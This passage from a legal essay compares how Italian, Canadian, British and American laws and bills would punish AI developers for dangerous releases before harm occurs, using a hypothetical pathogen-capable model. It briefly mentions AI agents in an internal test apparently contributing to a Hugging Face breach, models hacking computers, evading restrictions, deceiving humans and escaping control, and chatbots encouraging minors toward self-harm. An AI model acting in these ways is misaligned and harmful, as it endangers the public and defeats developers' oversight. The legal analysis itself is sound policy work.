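That argument will probably fail. When the definition of an Italian crime includes danger caused by the conduct, courts normally require proof that the danger arose in the particular case. A person who sets fire to his own property, for example, is guilty of arson only if the fire endangers public safety. The government also had to stay within parliament's instructions, and the Constitutional Court can strike down a decree that exceeds them. The safest reading is that article 437-bis remains a concrete endangerment offence.

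The prosecutor therefore has to prove that danger resulted from the missing safeguard, which raises the same difficulty as the word "thereby" in Borowski's case. Comparing the danger with and without the safeguard is fairly simple for a missing guard rail but harder for a neural network, because even its developers may not know why it behaved as it did.

It can also be hard to say when the danger began. The traffic system without an override might work perfectly for a year before an inspector notices the omission. The prosecutor would say that drivers had been one fault away from a crash the whole time, while the defence would say that a fault nobody has ever seen is only hypothetical. Experts could help settle the matter by running the same software on recorded traffic. If it sometimes failed, the danger would look much more real.

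### Who decides which measures are necessary

According to Agenda Digitale, the draft punished people who left out measures "suitable" for preventing malfunctions. In Mondaq's account of the final text, the measures must also be *previste*, meaning prescribed or provided for. This seems fairer to defendants because it implies that somebody must have set the requirement in advance, though it does not identify who.

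The AI Act is the obvious source for the developer's duties. It requires high-risk systems to be robust, secure and open to human supervision. These duties are very general. European standards bodies are meant to turn them into technical specifications, though a developer can comply in other ways. If Italian courts rely on the specifications, the standards bodies will in effect write part of a criminal law. If they rely on the general duties, a judge will have to decide afterwards what the developer should have done. Defendants could object that Italy's constitution requires crimes to be reasonably precise.

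The AI Act phases in its duties over several years, while article 437-bis took effect all at once. A developer might therefore also argue that nobody had "prescribed" a measure until the duty behind it applied.

An offence that covers only measures somebody has already prescribed also has the weakness of a regulator's list of dangerous capabilities, which leaves out dangers that only the developer has discovered. Parliament had asked for a crime that included failing to *update* safety measures, which would cover a danger discovered late, but published accounts of the final article mention only failing to adopt them. A prosecutor could still reasonably argue that a company that knowingly leaves a fault unrepaired has failed to adopt the measure that would repair it.

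### Why the most capable models may fall outside

The larger gap concerns general-purpose models. The decree uses the definitions in the AI Act, which distinguishes general-purpose models from high-risk systems. A system is usually high-risk because of its intended use, for instance in a medical device or in running an electricity grid. A model that answers questions on any subject does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful.

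The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission enforces those duties with fines. Breaking them is not in itself a crime under article 437-bis.

The odd result is that under this article someone can go to prison for selling a traffic-light controller without an override, but probably not for publishing a model that teaches novices to make a pathogen. Agenda Digitale thought each of parliament's criteria had a close counterpart in the draft. But the draft already covered only high-risk systems, a limit the criteria did not contain. The government may, understandably, have wanted to punish omissions only where detailed safety duties existed.

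The penalties also depend little on how many people are in danger. In the draft, endangering public safety carried two to eight years, the same as endangering the state. The final version sets one to five years for endangering either public or individual safety. A judge can still sentence near the top of that range when a whole city was at risk, but the maximum is the same as for endangering one driver.

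### Canada's crime of making a harmful system available

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. Section 39 would have applied to a person who, without lawful excuse, made an AI system available for use knowing its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to an individual, or substantial damage to an individual's property. Recklessness about that likelihood would also have been enough.

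These elements alone would almost make an endangerment offence, but the section also required that "the use of the system causes such harm or damage", which made it a result crime. A second part covered people who made a system available in order to defraud the public and cause an individual substantial economic loss, and it too required the loss to occur.

A court could have fined a company up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater, and imprisoned an individual for up to five years less a day. A developer with global revenue of C$20 billion could have been fined up to C$1 billion, hundreds of times the Italian maximum.

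Under section 39, prosecutors would have had to connect the harm to the use of the system, but not to prove that the developer had caused it by releasing the system. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the developer would have found it harder to argue, as the heroin supplier did in *Kennedy*, that somebody else's free choice broke the chain of causation.

But section 39 required harm, so it did not cover near misses. If the police had caught the terrorist the day before his attack, the developer would have committed no offence under that section, however reckless the release was. The developer would not have been guilty of an attempt either, because an attempt in Canada requires intent to commit the crime.

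The word "likely" would also have made prosecution difficult, even after a disaster. In the earlier example of a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal attack, a company could have said truthfully that harm was unlikely. The section did not lower the required probability for more serious harms. It also covered property damage only if the property belonged to an *individual*, so breaking into a company's servers would not have counted. It probably would not have covered an internal test either, since the developer would not have made the system available to anyone.

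Canada's existing law is in one respect tougher than the bill was, because common nuisance, the offence in Thornton's case, does not require anyone to fall ill.

The bill would also have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm. Failing to do so would have been an offence whether or not harm followed. A company could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue. Individuals would not have faced prison, and a defendant could have escaped conviction by proving due diligence. In effect, the government kept prison for cases in which somebody had been hurt and used fines to deal with risk. That is defensible, but the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023 the minister responsible proposed amendments that would have specified the types of system and added duties for general-purpose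 ones.

Bill C-27 was still before a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ended the session and every unfinished bill in it, so Parliament never made a final decision on Bill C-27. The bill's failure is therefore little evidence of whether Canadian legislators objected to section 39.

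### Britain's ban on child abuse image generators

The British government announced in February 2025 that it would ban AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, and Parliament included the ban in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a tool is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covers programs and electronic data made or adapted to create these images or to make them easier to create.

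The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone used the tool, that it put a particular child at risk or that it ever produced an image, so the offence is a clear case of abstract endangerment. Someone who trains an image model for this purpose and stores it on their computer is guilty even if they never run it.

Legislators could be strict because a tool made for this purpose has almost no legitimate use. A jury does not need to weigh the tool's benefits against its risks or estimate how likely an attack is. People can also know in advance what the ban forbids, which addresses Robinson's complaint about crimes of recklessness. A pathogen model would be harder to ban in this way because it also has legitimate uses.

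A prosecutor therefore has to prove the tool's purpose. Many offenders start with an ordinary open-weight image model and train it further on abusive pictures. Anyone who does this has adapted the model and is guilty. The company that published the original did not make it to create abuse images, even if it knew some people would use it that way.

The law has exceptions for people who need to handle such a tool to investigate crime, and for the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. But creating these images was already a crime, so even a well-meaning developer who tested whether a model could produce them risked breaking the law. In November 2025 the government proposed to let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection charities to run such tests. Any country that banned the possession of models with dangerous biological abilities would need a similar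 arrangement, or the ban would also stop the testers who discover those abilities.

The offence has now been enacted, but parts of the Act take effect at different times, so a prosecutor would have to check that the offence was in force when the defendant made or possessed the tool.

Britain has an older offence that depends less on a tool's purpose. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who supplies a program or data *believing* that it is likely to be used for hacking can face up to two years in prison, even if nobody uses it. A developer that expected criminals to use its model for hacking could in theory be guilty on the day of release. Under their guidance, however, prosecutors should consider whether people widely use the tool for lawful purposes, and millions of programmers use AI models to write ordinary code.

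### The same release under all three laws

Suppose a company has a general-purpose model that writes text and makes images. The company's tests show that users can easily defeat the safeguards, then get useful help with making a pathogen or generate sexual images of children. Engineers propose repairs that would take a month. The executives read the test results and publish the model's weights without the repairs. Nobody has misused the model yet.

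| | Italy, article 437-bis | Canada, proposed section 39 | Britain, image-generator offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger or harm required | Danger to people or to state security | Serious harm, or substantial damage to an individual's property | None |
| Other main element | Leaving safety measures out of a high-risk system | Knowing, or being reckless about, the likelihood of harm | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool intended for abuse images |
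| Longest prison term for a developer | 5 years, or 8 if state security is at risk | 5 years less a day | 5 years |
| Result for this release | Probably no crime, because the model is not high-risk | No crime unless harm follows | Probably no crime, because the model has general uses |

In Italy, the prosecutor would first have to show that the model was a high-risk system, and she would probably fail. If she succeeded, the company's knowledge of the failures would be strong evidence of intent or gross negligence. The case would be much stronger if the company had instead sold the model as a controller for chemical plants, knowing that operators could not reliably shut it down. Even then, she would need experts to show that the missing control had created a danger.

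Under the Canadian bill, the executives' decision would have looked reckless if they had realised that serious harm was likely. But the company would still have been innocent on the day it published the model. It could have become guilty a year later, without doing anything further, if a user killed someone with the model's help. If two companies had made identical releases with identical risks, a court could have convicted only the one whose customer went on to cause serious harm.

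In Britain, the tests prove only that the company knew what its model could produce, not that it made the model for that purpose. A customer who downloads the weights and trains them to be more reliable at producing abuse images commits the offence at once. The executives might also be guilty if they had advertised the missing safeguards to people looking for such images, since a jury could then infer that the model was made to produce them.

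Small changes in wording would alter these results. Canadian legislators could have covered the release by deleting the requirement of actual harm, although "likely" would still have excluded improbable disasters. Italy could extend article 437-bis to the general-purpose models already subject to safety duties under the AI Act, which would give courts some basis for deciding which measures the company should have taken. Britain's offence is the hardest to adapt. If it covered every tool that can produce abuse images, rather than only those made or adapted for that purpose, it could criminalise the publishers of many ordinary image models.

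## American bills that would punish AI developers before harm occurs

Since 2024, American legislators have proposed several ways to penalise an AI developer before anyone is hurt. Some bills would punish a developer for creating an unreasonable risk, which is close to reckless endangerment. The strictest would make it a crime even to possess certain systems, much as Britain does with tools made to generate abuse images. Others would punish a developer only if it disobeyed an order to stop. The first bill to attract wide attention, from California, had civil penalties by the time it passed, but it described the release of the pathogen model more directly than any existing crime does.

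### California's rule against unreasonable risk

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and some expensively modified versions of those models. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The same rule applied to using the model internally for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

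Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious crime. Slabe was troubled that an AI agent cannot commit a crime. The bill's drafters avoided this problem by using the criminal law to describe the agent's behaviour but placing the duty on the developer.

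The words "materially enable" in SB 1047 would have helped the state if a developer blamed the attacker. The bill treated a terrorist's free choice to use the model as part of the risk that the developer had to prevent, unlike the homicide law in the heroin case, *Kennedy*.

The exception for evaluation would have made the bill harder to apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The state would have had to argue that running the agents without adequate monitoring was not a reasonable evaluation. That argument is plausible, but the bill did not define "reasonable".

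Wiener presented the bill as a way to make companies do the safety testing they had already promised to do. Opponents, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Developers of open-weight models feared that they would be held responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. The bill limited this responsibility, since someone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model could legally become its developer. However, most people who remove a model's safeguards spend far less than that.

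Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, although a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a fair criticism of the threshold but a weak argument against forbidding unreasonable risks, because the legislature could have applied the same rule to cheaper models.

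### When the state could have sued without harm

SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to sue a developer before a disaster occurred. The bill required developers to guard against disasters that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Some accounts wrongly suggested that developers would be liable only after such a disaster.

He could ask a court for an order against a developer that had broken any of its duties, such as the duty to write and follow a safety plan. To collect the main civil penalty, he also had to show that the breach had caused death, bodily injury, theft or damage to property, or that it amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A breach that injured one person could therefore lead to a penalty even if nothing close to a critical harm had happened.

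Earlier versions of the bill gave the attorney general more freedom to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Wiener narrowed that power in August 2024, shortly before the final votes, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. Under the remaining wording, a developer in the pathogen case would have argued that an attack needing months of laboratory work was not imminent. The state could have replied that "imminent" applied only to "risk", and that a "threat to public safety" did not have to be imminent.

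The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a later violation, regardless of how many people the developer had endangered. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

### Whether developers could have gone to prison

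Until August 2024, SB 1047 also required developers to certify some facts to the state under penalty of perjury. Perjury is a felony in California, with a maximum sentence of four years. Opponents in the venture capital industry warned that developers could go to prison. Wiener replied that nobody would be imprisoned for failing to foresee how others might misuse a model, because perjury requires a deliberate lie.

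He was right about the ordinary case. California's perjury statute applies to a person who wilfully states something he knows to be false. An engineer who honestly but mistakenly certified that a model was safe would not have been guilty.

The opponents had a better point than that answer suggests. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true the same as one he knows to be false. Nobody can be certain what a new model will do, so an engineer who certified its safety without qualification might have worried about this rule. But a prosecutor would still have had to prove a wilful falsehood, and a careful engineer could have written that the statement was true to the best of her knowledge.

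Wiener replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, and the bill that reached Newsom had no criminal penalties. Even in earlier drafts, the crime was lying to the state about a danger. A developer that truthfully reported an alarming test result and released the model anyway could have broken the rule against unreasonable risk but would not have committed perjury.

### How New York lost its ban on dangerous releases

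New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. The RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, resulting from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Civil penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

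Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They replaced the ban on deployment with duties much like those in California's SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

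Hochul wanted New York and California to have a common standard, which is easier for companies to follow than two. Technology companies had also argued that "unreasonable risk" was too uncertain a test for engineers to apply. Under the version that passed in 2025, New York could have sued the company in the pathogen case because its release was too dangerous, but the amended law would require the state to show that the company had broken its own published plan, misled people or failed to report an incident.

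A company's plan might well rule out the release. If the company had promised to put strong safeguards on any model it published that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, publishing one with weak safeguards would break that promise. Because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break, the law gives developers some reason to write cautious plans in vague language, although regulators can object if a plan leaves out required subjects.

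### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

The most severe proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules.

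Superintelligence usually means AI that is much more capable than people at almost everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar published earlier that month, set a lower threshold, including any system that matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Their announcement of the bill instead described a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both descriptions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity.

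Besides superintelligence, the bill bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

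One such characteristic would be enough to ban a system. Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, and that running one inside a company would count as deployment. The law would therefore apply to the pathogen model well before its release. A company that finished training the model and locked it away would still possess a banned system, and an investor who paid for its development might also have broken the law.

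The pause is a separate restriction, so a model with none of the banned characteristics could still be illegal to develop while it was in force. The pause would last until the new department had set its rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before deploying it.

### What a defendant would have to be reckless about

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the penalties would apply to people who "recklessly violate the law". Reason reports that they cover both reckless and intentional violations. On both accounts, the recklessness concerns breaking the prohibition, not putting people in danger, so the offence is very different from reckless endangerment.

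Suppose an executive knows that the company's last model could help design biological weapons. Her staff warn that a new, stronger model probably can too, and she continues training it without checking. If the warning is correct, she has probably been reckless about whether the system has a banned characteristic. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone could steal the model or that its safeguards were weak.

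Suppose the company keeps the same model on an isolated machine in a guarded building. Under the Model Penal Code's endangerment offence, the executive could argue that the model put nobody at risk, but that argument would not help her under the Ban Act, because the model would still have the banned characteristic. The recklessness requirement would instead protect a defendant whose careful tests had given no reason to suspect that the model had the characteristic.

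"Recklessly violate the law" could also require a person to be aware that she may be breaking the law. American courts have usually been reluctant to read regulatory crimes that way. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped acids without describing them on the shipping papers as federal rules required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" such a rule. The Supreme Court held that the company had to know what it was shipping, but the government did not have to prove it knew about the rule. The justices thought that people who handle dangerous materials should expect regulation. AI developers could hardly claim to be surprised by regulation either, so a court would probably require recklessness about the facts, not about the law.

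The Ban Act therefore comes closest to an abstract endangerment offence. Under the Act, a company could not ask the jury to weigh the risk against the vaccines its model might help develop.

### Who could be punished, and how severely

According to Tom's Guide, "certain company decisionmakers" and individuals who do not belong to a company could face prison. This would include a person who builds a banned system alone, but it does not seem to include a company engineer who only follows instructions. The maximum sentence is 20 years, nearly three times the maximum for risking a catastrophe in Pennsylvania and twenty times the usual maximum that Moriarty found for reckless endangerment.

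The sponsors say 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The main federal statute on atomic weapons is harsher, with a sentence of at least 25 years and possibly life in prison, but it requires a person to act *knowingly*. The Ban Act would impose a lower maximum on people who were only reckless. A person can far more easily be unsure whether a model can deceive people than whether they are building an atomic bomb.

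Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. Courts could also order the company to forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. This would deter a large AI developer much more than the fines for most endangerment offences, but a court might hesitate to close a company with thousands of employees because of one model. Prosecutors may also decline to bring a case if the penalty seems too severe.

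According to the sponsors' summaries, the bills would also penalize anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans. An attempt ordinarily requires purpose, so this would cover a company that tried to build superintelligence and failed, but not one that only risked producing it. The summaries do not explain how a jury should judge an attempt to build something that nobody has built.

### The case for the ban and the case against it

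*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, relies heavily on AI companies' own commitments. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if they could not operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and that recent hacking by the companies' models shows the need for a law. They also claim that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon that kills tens of millions of people.

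Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. If he is right, it would make no sense to wait until someone is harmed, because the first disaster might leave nobody to prosecute. This is the best argument for a ban that requires no proof of harm, but it depends on a prediction that many experts reject. It is also a stronger argument for banning superintelligence than for banning some of the listed precursors.

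Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalize today's AI because of what later systems might do. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they introduced the bill, that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, some leading developers would be violating the ban as soon as it took effect. The magazine also cites METR's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that automate it.

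Casar might answer that this is the intention. He has said the bill would immediately halt some dangerous capabilities but let other AI systems continue. Tom's Guide likewise says it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The bill's reach would depend largely on how courts read the list. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a literal ban on the capacity to deceive humans would cover ordinary products. A court could avoid this result by applying the ban only to models that deceive people on their own initiative, or that do it well enough to escape control.

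Like Britain's ban on image generators, the bill could also discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that found one would learn that it possessed a banned system. The proposed department would supervise the removal of these capabilities, which implies that companies could report them somehow, but the law would also need to protect companies that reported promptly.

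Even some groups that fear superintelligence have not fully backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". In November, his organisation joined the lawsuit in a California court to stop five companies from developing new models, so its reservations about a ban may concern the method more than the aim. Other critics do not want America to pause unless China agrees to do the same. Under the bill, the government would have to seek such agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect without them.

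### The GUARD Act and chatbots that endanger children

The GUARD Act, a bill on children's use of chatbots, comes closest to creating a crime of reckless endangerment specifically for AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025, after parents had told a Senate hearing about children who died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots. RSN's *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’* describes the bill's main civil rules, which would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and require the companions to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

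As introduced, the bill also contained two crimes. The first would apply to anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it "poses a risk" of encouraging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct or to create images of it. This is a concrete endangerment offence because prosecutors would have to prove that the particular chatbot posed this risk. They would not have to prove that any child had done what the chatbot suggested.

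The second crime covers a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury, or imminent physical or sexual violence. Unlike the first, it requires that the chatbot actually do so. But nobody has to follow the encouragement, so a company could be guilty even if a teenager closed the conversation and came to no harm. The difference between the two crimes depends on a few words, so amendments could easily change it.

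The GUARD Act's recklessness requirement concerns the danger, or the chatbot's dangerous behaviour, whereas the Ban Act's concerns the prohibition. If a company's tests showed that its chatbot sometimes suggested sexual acts to users who said they were 13, and the company launched it anyway, the test report would be the main evidence of recklessness. A company that had tested carefully and found nothing would have a good defence, even if the chatbot later behaved dangerously.

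The bill as introduced sets a fine of up to $100,000 for each offence, with no prison term. One fine would be small for a large developer. The total could grow quickly if courts counted every child or conversation as a separate offence, but a single launch may count only once if the offence is making the chatbot available.

The words "a risk" also set a very low threshold, because a chatbot with millions of young users will almost certainly say something harmful to one of them eventually. A court would probably use the reckless disregard requirement to exclude risks that the company had done its best to reduce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill mainly because it requires age verification, which would make adults prove who they are too. Other opponents expect companies to shut teenagers out of useful services to avoid liability.

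The bill would not help the prosecutor in the pathogen case, because it addresses risks to minors. If Congress replaced those risks with the risk of helping someone make a pathogen, the same wording would cover the release on the day it happened. It would also avoid some of the doubts about ordinary reckless endangerment, because the offence would clearly apply to software and to danger arising from a chatbot's advice.

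### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Their June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), had already devoted its first part to governing frontier AI.

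WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes how the FRONTIER Act would work. Developers would undergo audits and assessments that vary with their revenue and resources. A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce could license independent organisations to do the assessments. If a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development. A company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

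On this account, the crime would be disobeying a government order issued after an official had decided there was a danger. A prosecutor would need to prove that the secretary issued the order and that the company violated it. The prosecutor would not have to persuade a jury that a model could help someone make a pathogen, which is the hardest part of the case under the Model Penal Code.

The Clean Air Act already works this way in emergencies. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to stop when pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and a person who knowingly violates the order can go to prison for up to five years. This approach would also benefit companies, because they would know exactly what they had to stop doing, and nobody could punish them for misjudging a risk the government had not mentioned.

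The bill's rules for challenging an order would determine whether a company could argue at its criminal trial that the secretary was wrong. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a wartime case about a Boston meat dealer who had sold beef above the legal price, the Supreme Court held that Congress could require people to challenge a regulation in a separate civil procedure, and could bar those who had not done so from challenging it when they were prosecuted. A similar rule for AI would make convictions easier, but it would also give the secretary's finding great weight, so companies would need a fast and genuine chance to contest it.

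The main weakness is that an order may come too late. In the pathogen case, the company released its model a week ago and no official had ordered it not to, so it could not be guilty of disobedience, however alarming its test report was. An order issued today could still prevent most of the danger if the model is hosted, but not if its weights have been published. The Hugging Face breach would also have been over before the secretary could act, since OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended. The licensed assessors might have discovered the problem earlier, which is a good reason to combine emergency powers with regular inspections.

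The offence would also depend on the secretary's willingness to use the power, since nobody could disobey an order that was never made. WLRN reports that President Donald Trump, whose cabinet includes the commerce secretary, dismissed the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". A different government might use the power too readily, perhaps against a company it disliked.

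Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down, so that a company ordered to stop a model would be able to comply.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

Anthropic has promoted its own bill, which would let a judge, rather than an official, decide whether to block a release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* summarises the draft, based on a Politico report. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine developers and their models. If an evaluator found a serious enough risk, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for a judge to rule on.

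The risk would have to involve more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion of damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack that used AI, or a developer's loss of control over a model. The model in the pathogen case could clearly meet these conditions. A chatbot that encouraged children to harm themselves probably could not, even if many were at risk, because their injuries would not come from any of these causes.

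A judge would provide some protection against an official who acted for political reasons. The company could presumably challenge the government's evidence before it had to stop, and the judge would have to give reasons. But this would take time, and a developer could publish a model's weights in an afternoon. The draft would work much better if a company had to give notice before a release, or if a judge could issue a temporary order while the case was pending.

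Any criminal punishment could come from the ordinary law of contempt, which lets federal courts fine or imprison people who wilfully disobey their orders. In *United States v. United Mine Workers of America* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal contempt conviction of a union that had ignored an order against a strike, and held that people must obey such an order until a court overturns it. A developer that thought the judge had misunderstood its model would therefore have to appeal the order rather than release the model and argue about the risk at its trial.

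Anthropic says the draft contains "sensible policies" that it has recommended since June. Tom's Hardware questions whether these would be enough to keep a model under control. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, but companies that pay for their own inspections will usually prefer lenient inspectors. No other department, agency or officer could order a developer to stop releasing a model. If this rule covers state officials, it could prevent lawsuits like Florida's. Anthropic would benefit from the rule, although it would also spare developers conflicting orders.

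The draft also seems to cover less than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development. The reported court order concerns only a model's release, so it might not stop another internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Punishing a risk, a system or disobedience

The bills differ most in who decides what is too dangerous. If the crime is creating a risk, a jury decides after the release. If a bill bans a type of system, Congress decides in advance. If the crime is disobeying an order, an official or judge decides case by case.

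| Proposal | What would be punished | What has to be shown about danger | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Creating a risk or breaking safety duties | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, for the ban on release | Civil penalty of 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Creating a risk or breaking safety duties | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, for the ban on deployment | Civil penalty of $10 million, then $30 million |
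| RAISE Act, as amended | Breaking duties to plan, report and be truthful | Nothing about the release itself | Civil penalty of $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Making, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system | Only that the system has a banned characteristic | 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Creating a risk to minors, or providing a chatbot that encourages self-harm or violence | A risk of sexual exploitation, or harmful encouragement | Criminal fine of $100,000 per offence |
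| FRONTIER Act | Disobeying an official's order | Imminent catastrophic risk, as the commerce secretary finds | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | Disobeying a court's order | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, as a judge finds | Punishment for contempt |

The division is imperfect, because SB 1047 would have punished some breaches of procedure, such as failing to keep a proper safety plan, and the Ban Act would punish people who ignored its pause. But it helps explain why the bills could treat the same company so differently. A week after the pathogen release, the company's executives could face prison under the Ban Act but would have committed no crime under the FRONTIER Act. Under SB 1047, California could have asked a court to stop the release but could not have imprisoned anyone.

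A legislature could also combine these methods. It might ban a few capabilities outright, let officials issue emergency orders about new ones, and reserve a crime of recklessness for a company that discovered a grave danger before the government did and concealed it. That crime would cover the week between the release and the first official order, when the company may be the only one that knows about the risk.

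### The next Congress

None of these federal proposals would be easy to pass. The Ban Act was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and ABC News judged it unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a shorter "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support, Reason reports. The Ban Act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so the sponsors would have to decide how much help with research makes a system illegal. A bill limited to recursive self-improvement would not cover the pathogen model unless that model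 could also help to build its successor.

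## Whether creating the risk should be a crime

The sponsors of these bills assume that a developer can deserve punishment before its model injures anyone. Philosophers of criminal law have argued about that assumption for decades, usually with drivers and gunmen as their examples. Even if the assumption is correct, the threat of prison might not make AI companies more careful, and a ban on releasing models might violate the right to free speech.

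### Two developers who take the same gamble

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with the same weak safeguards, after their executives read the same test results. A terrorist uses the first company's model to start an epidemic, but nobody misuses the second's. If the only crimes that apply are result crimes like the one in Canada's bill, a court could convict only the first company's executives.

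Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that luck of this kind should make no difference. In their view, people deserve punishment for choosing to impose risks on others without a good enough reason, and they don't control what happens afterwards. Both groups of executives made the same choice, so they deserve the same punishment. The theory also implies that a developer who sincerely thought its model was harmless would deserve no punishment even if thousands of people died, because only the person's own beliefs count.

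Alexander and Ferzan also think that a person becomes culpable when he puts the risk beyond his control. Publishing a model's weights clearly does that. A company that hosts its model keeps more control because it can still shut the model down, although it cannot take back a dangerous answer once a user has read it.

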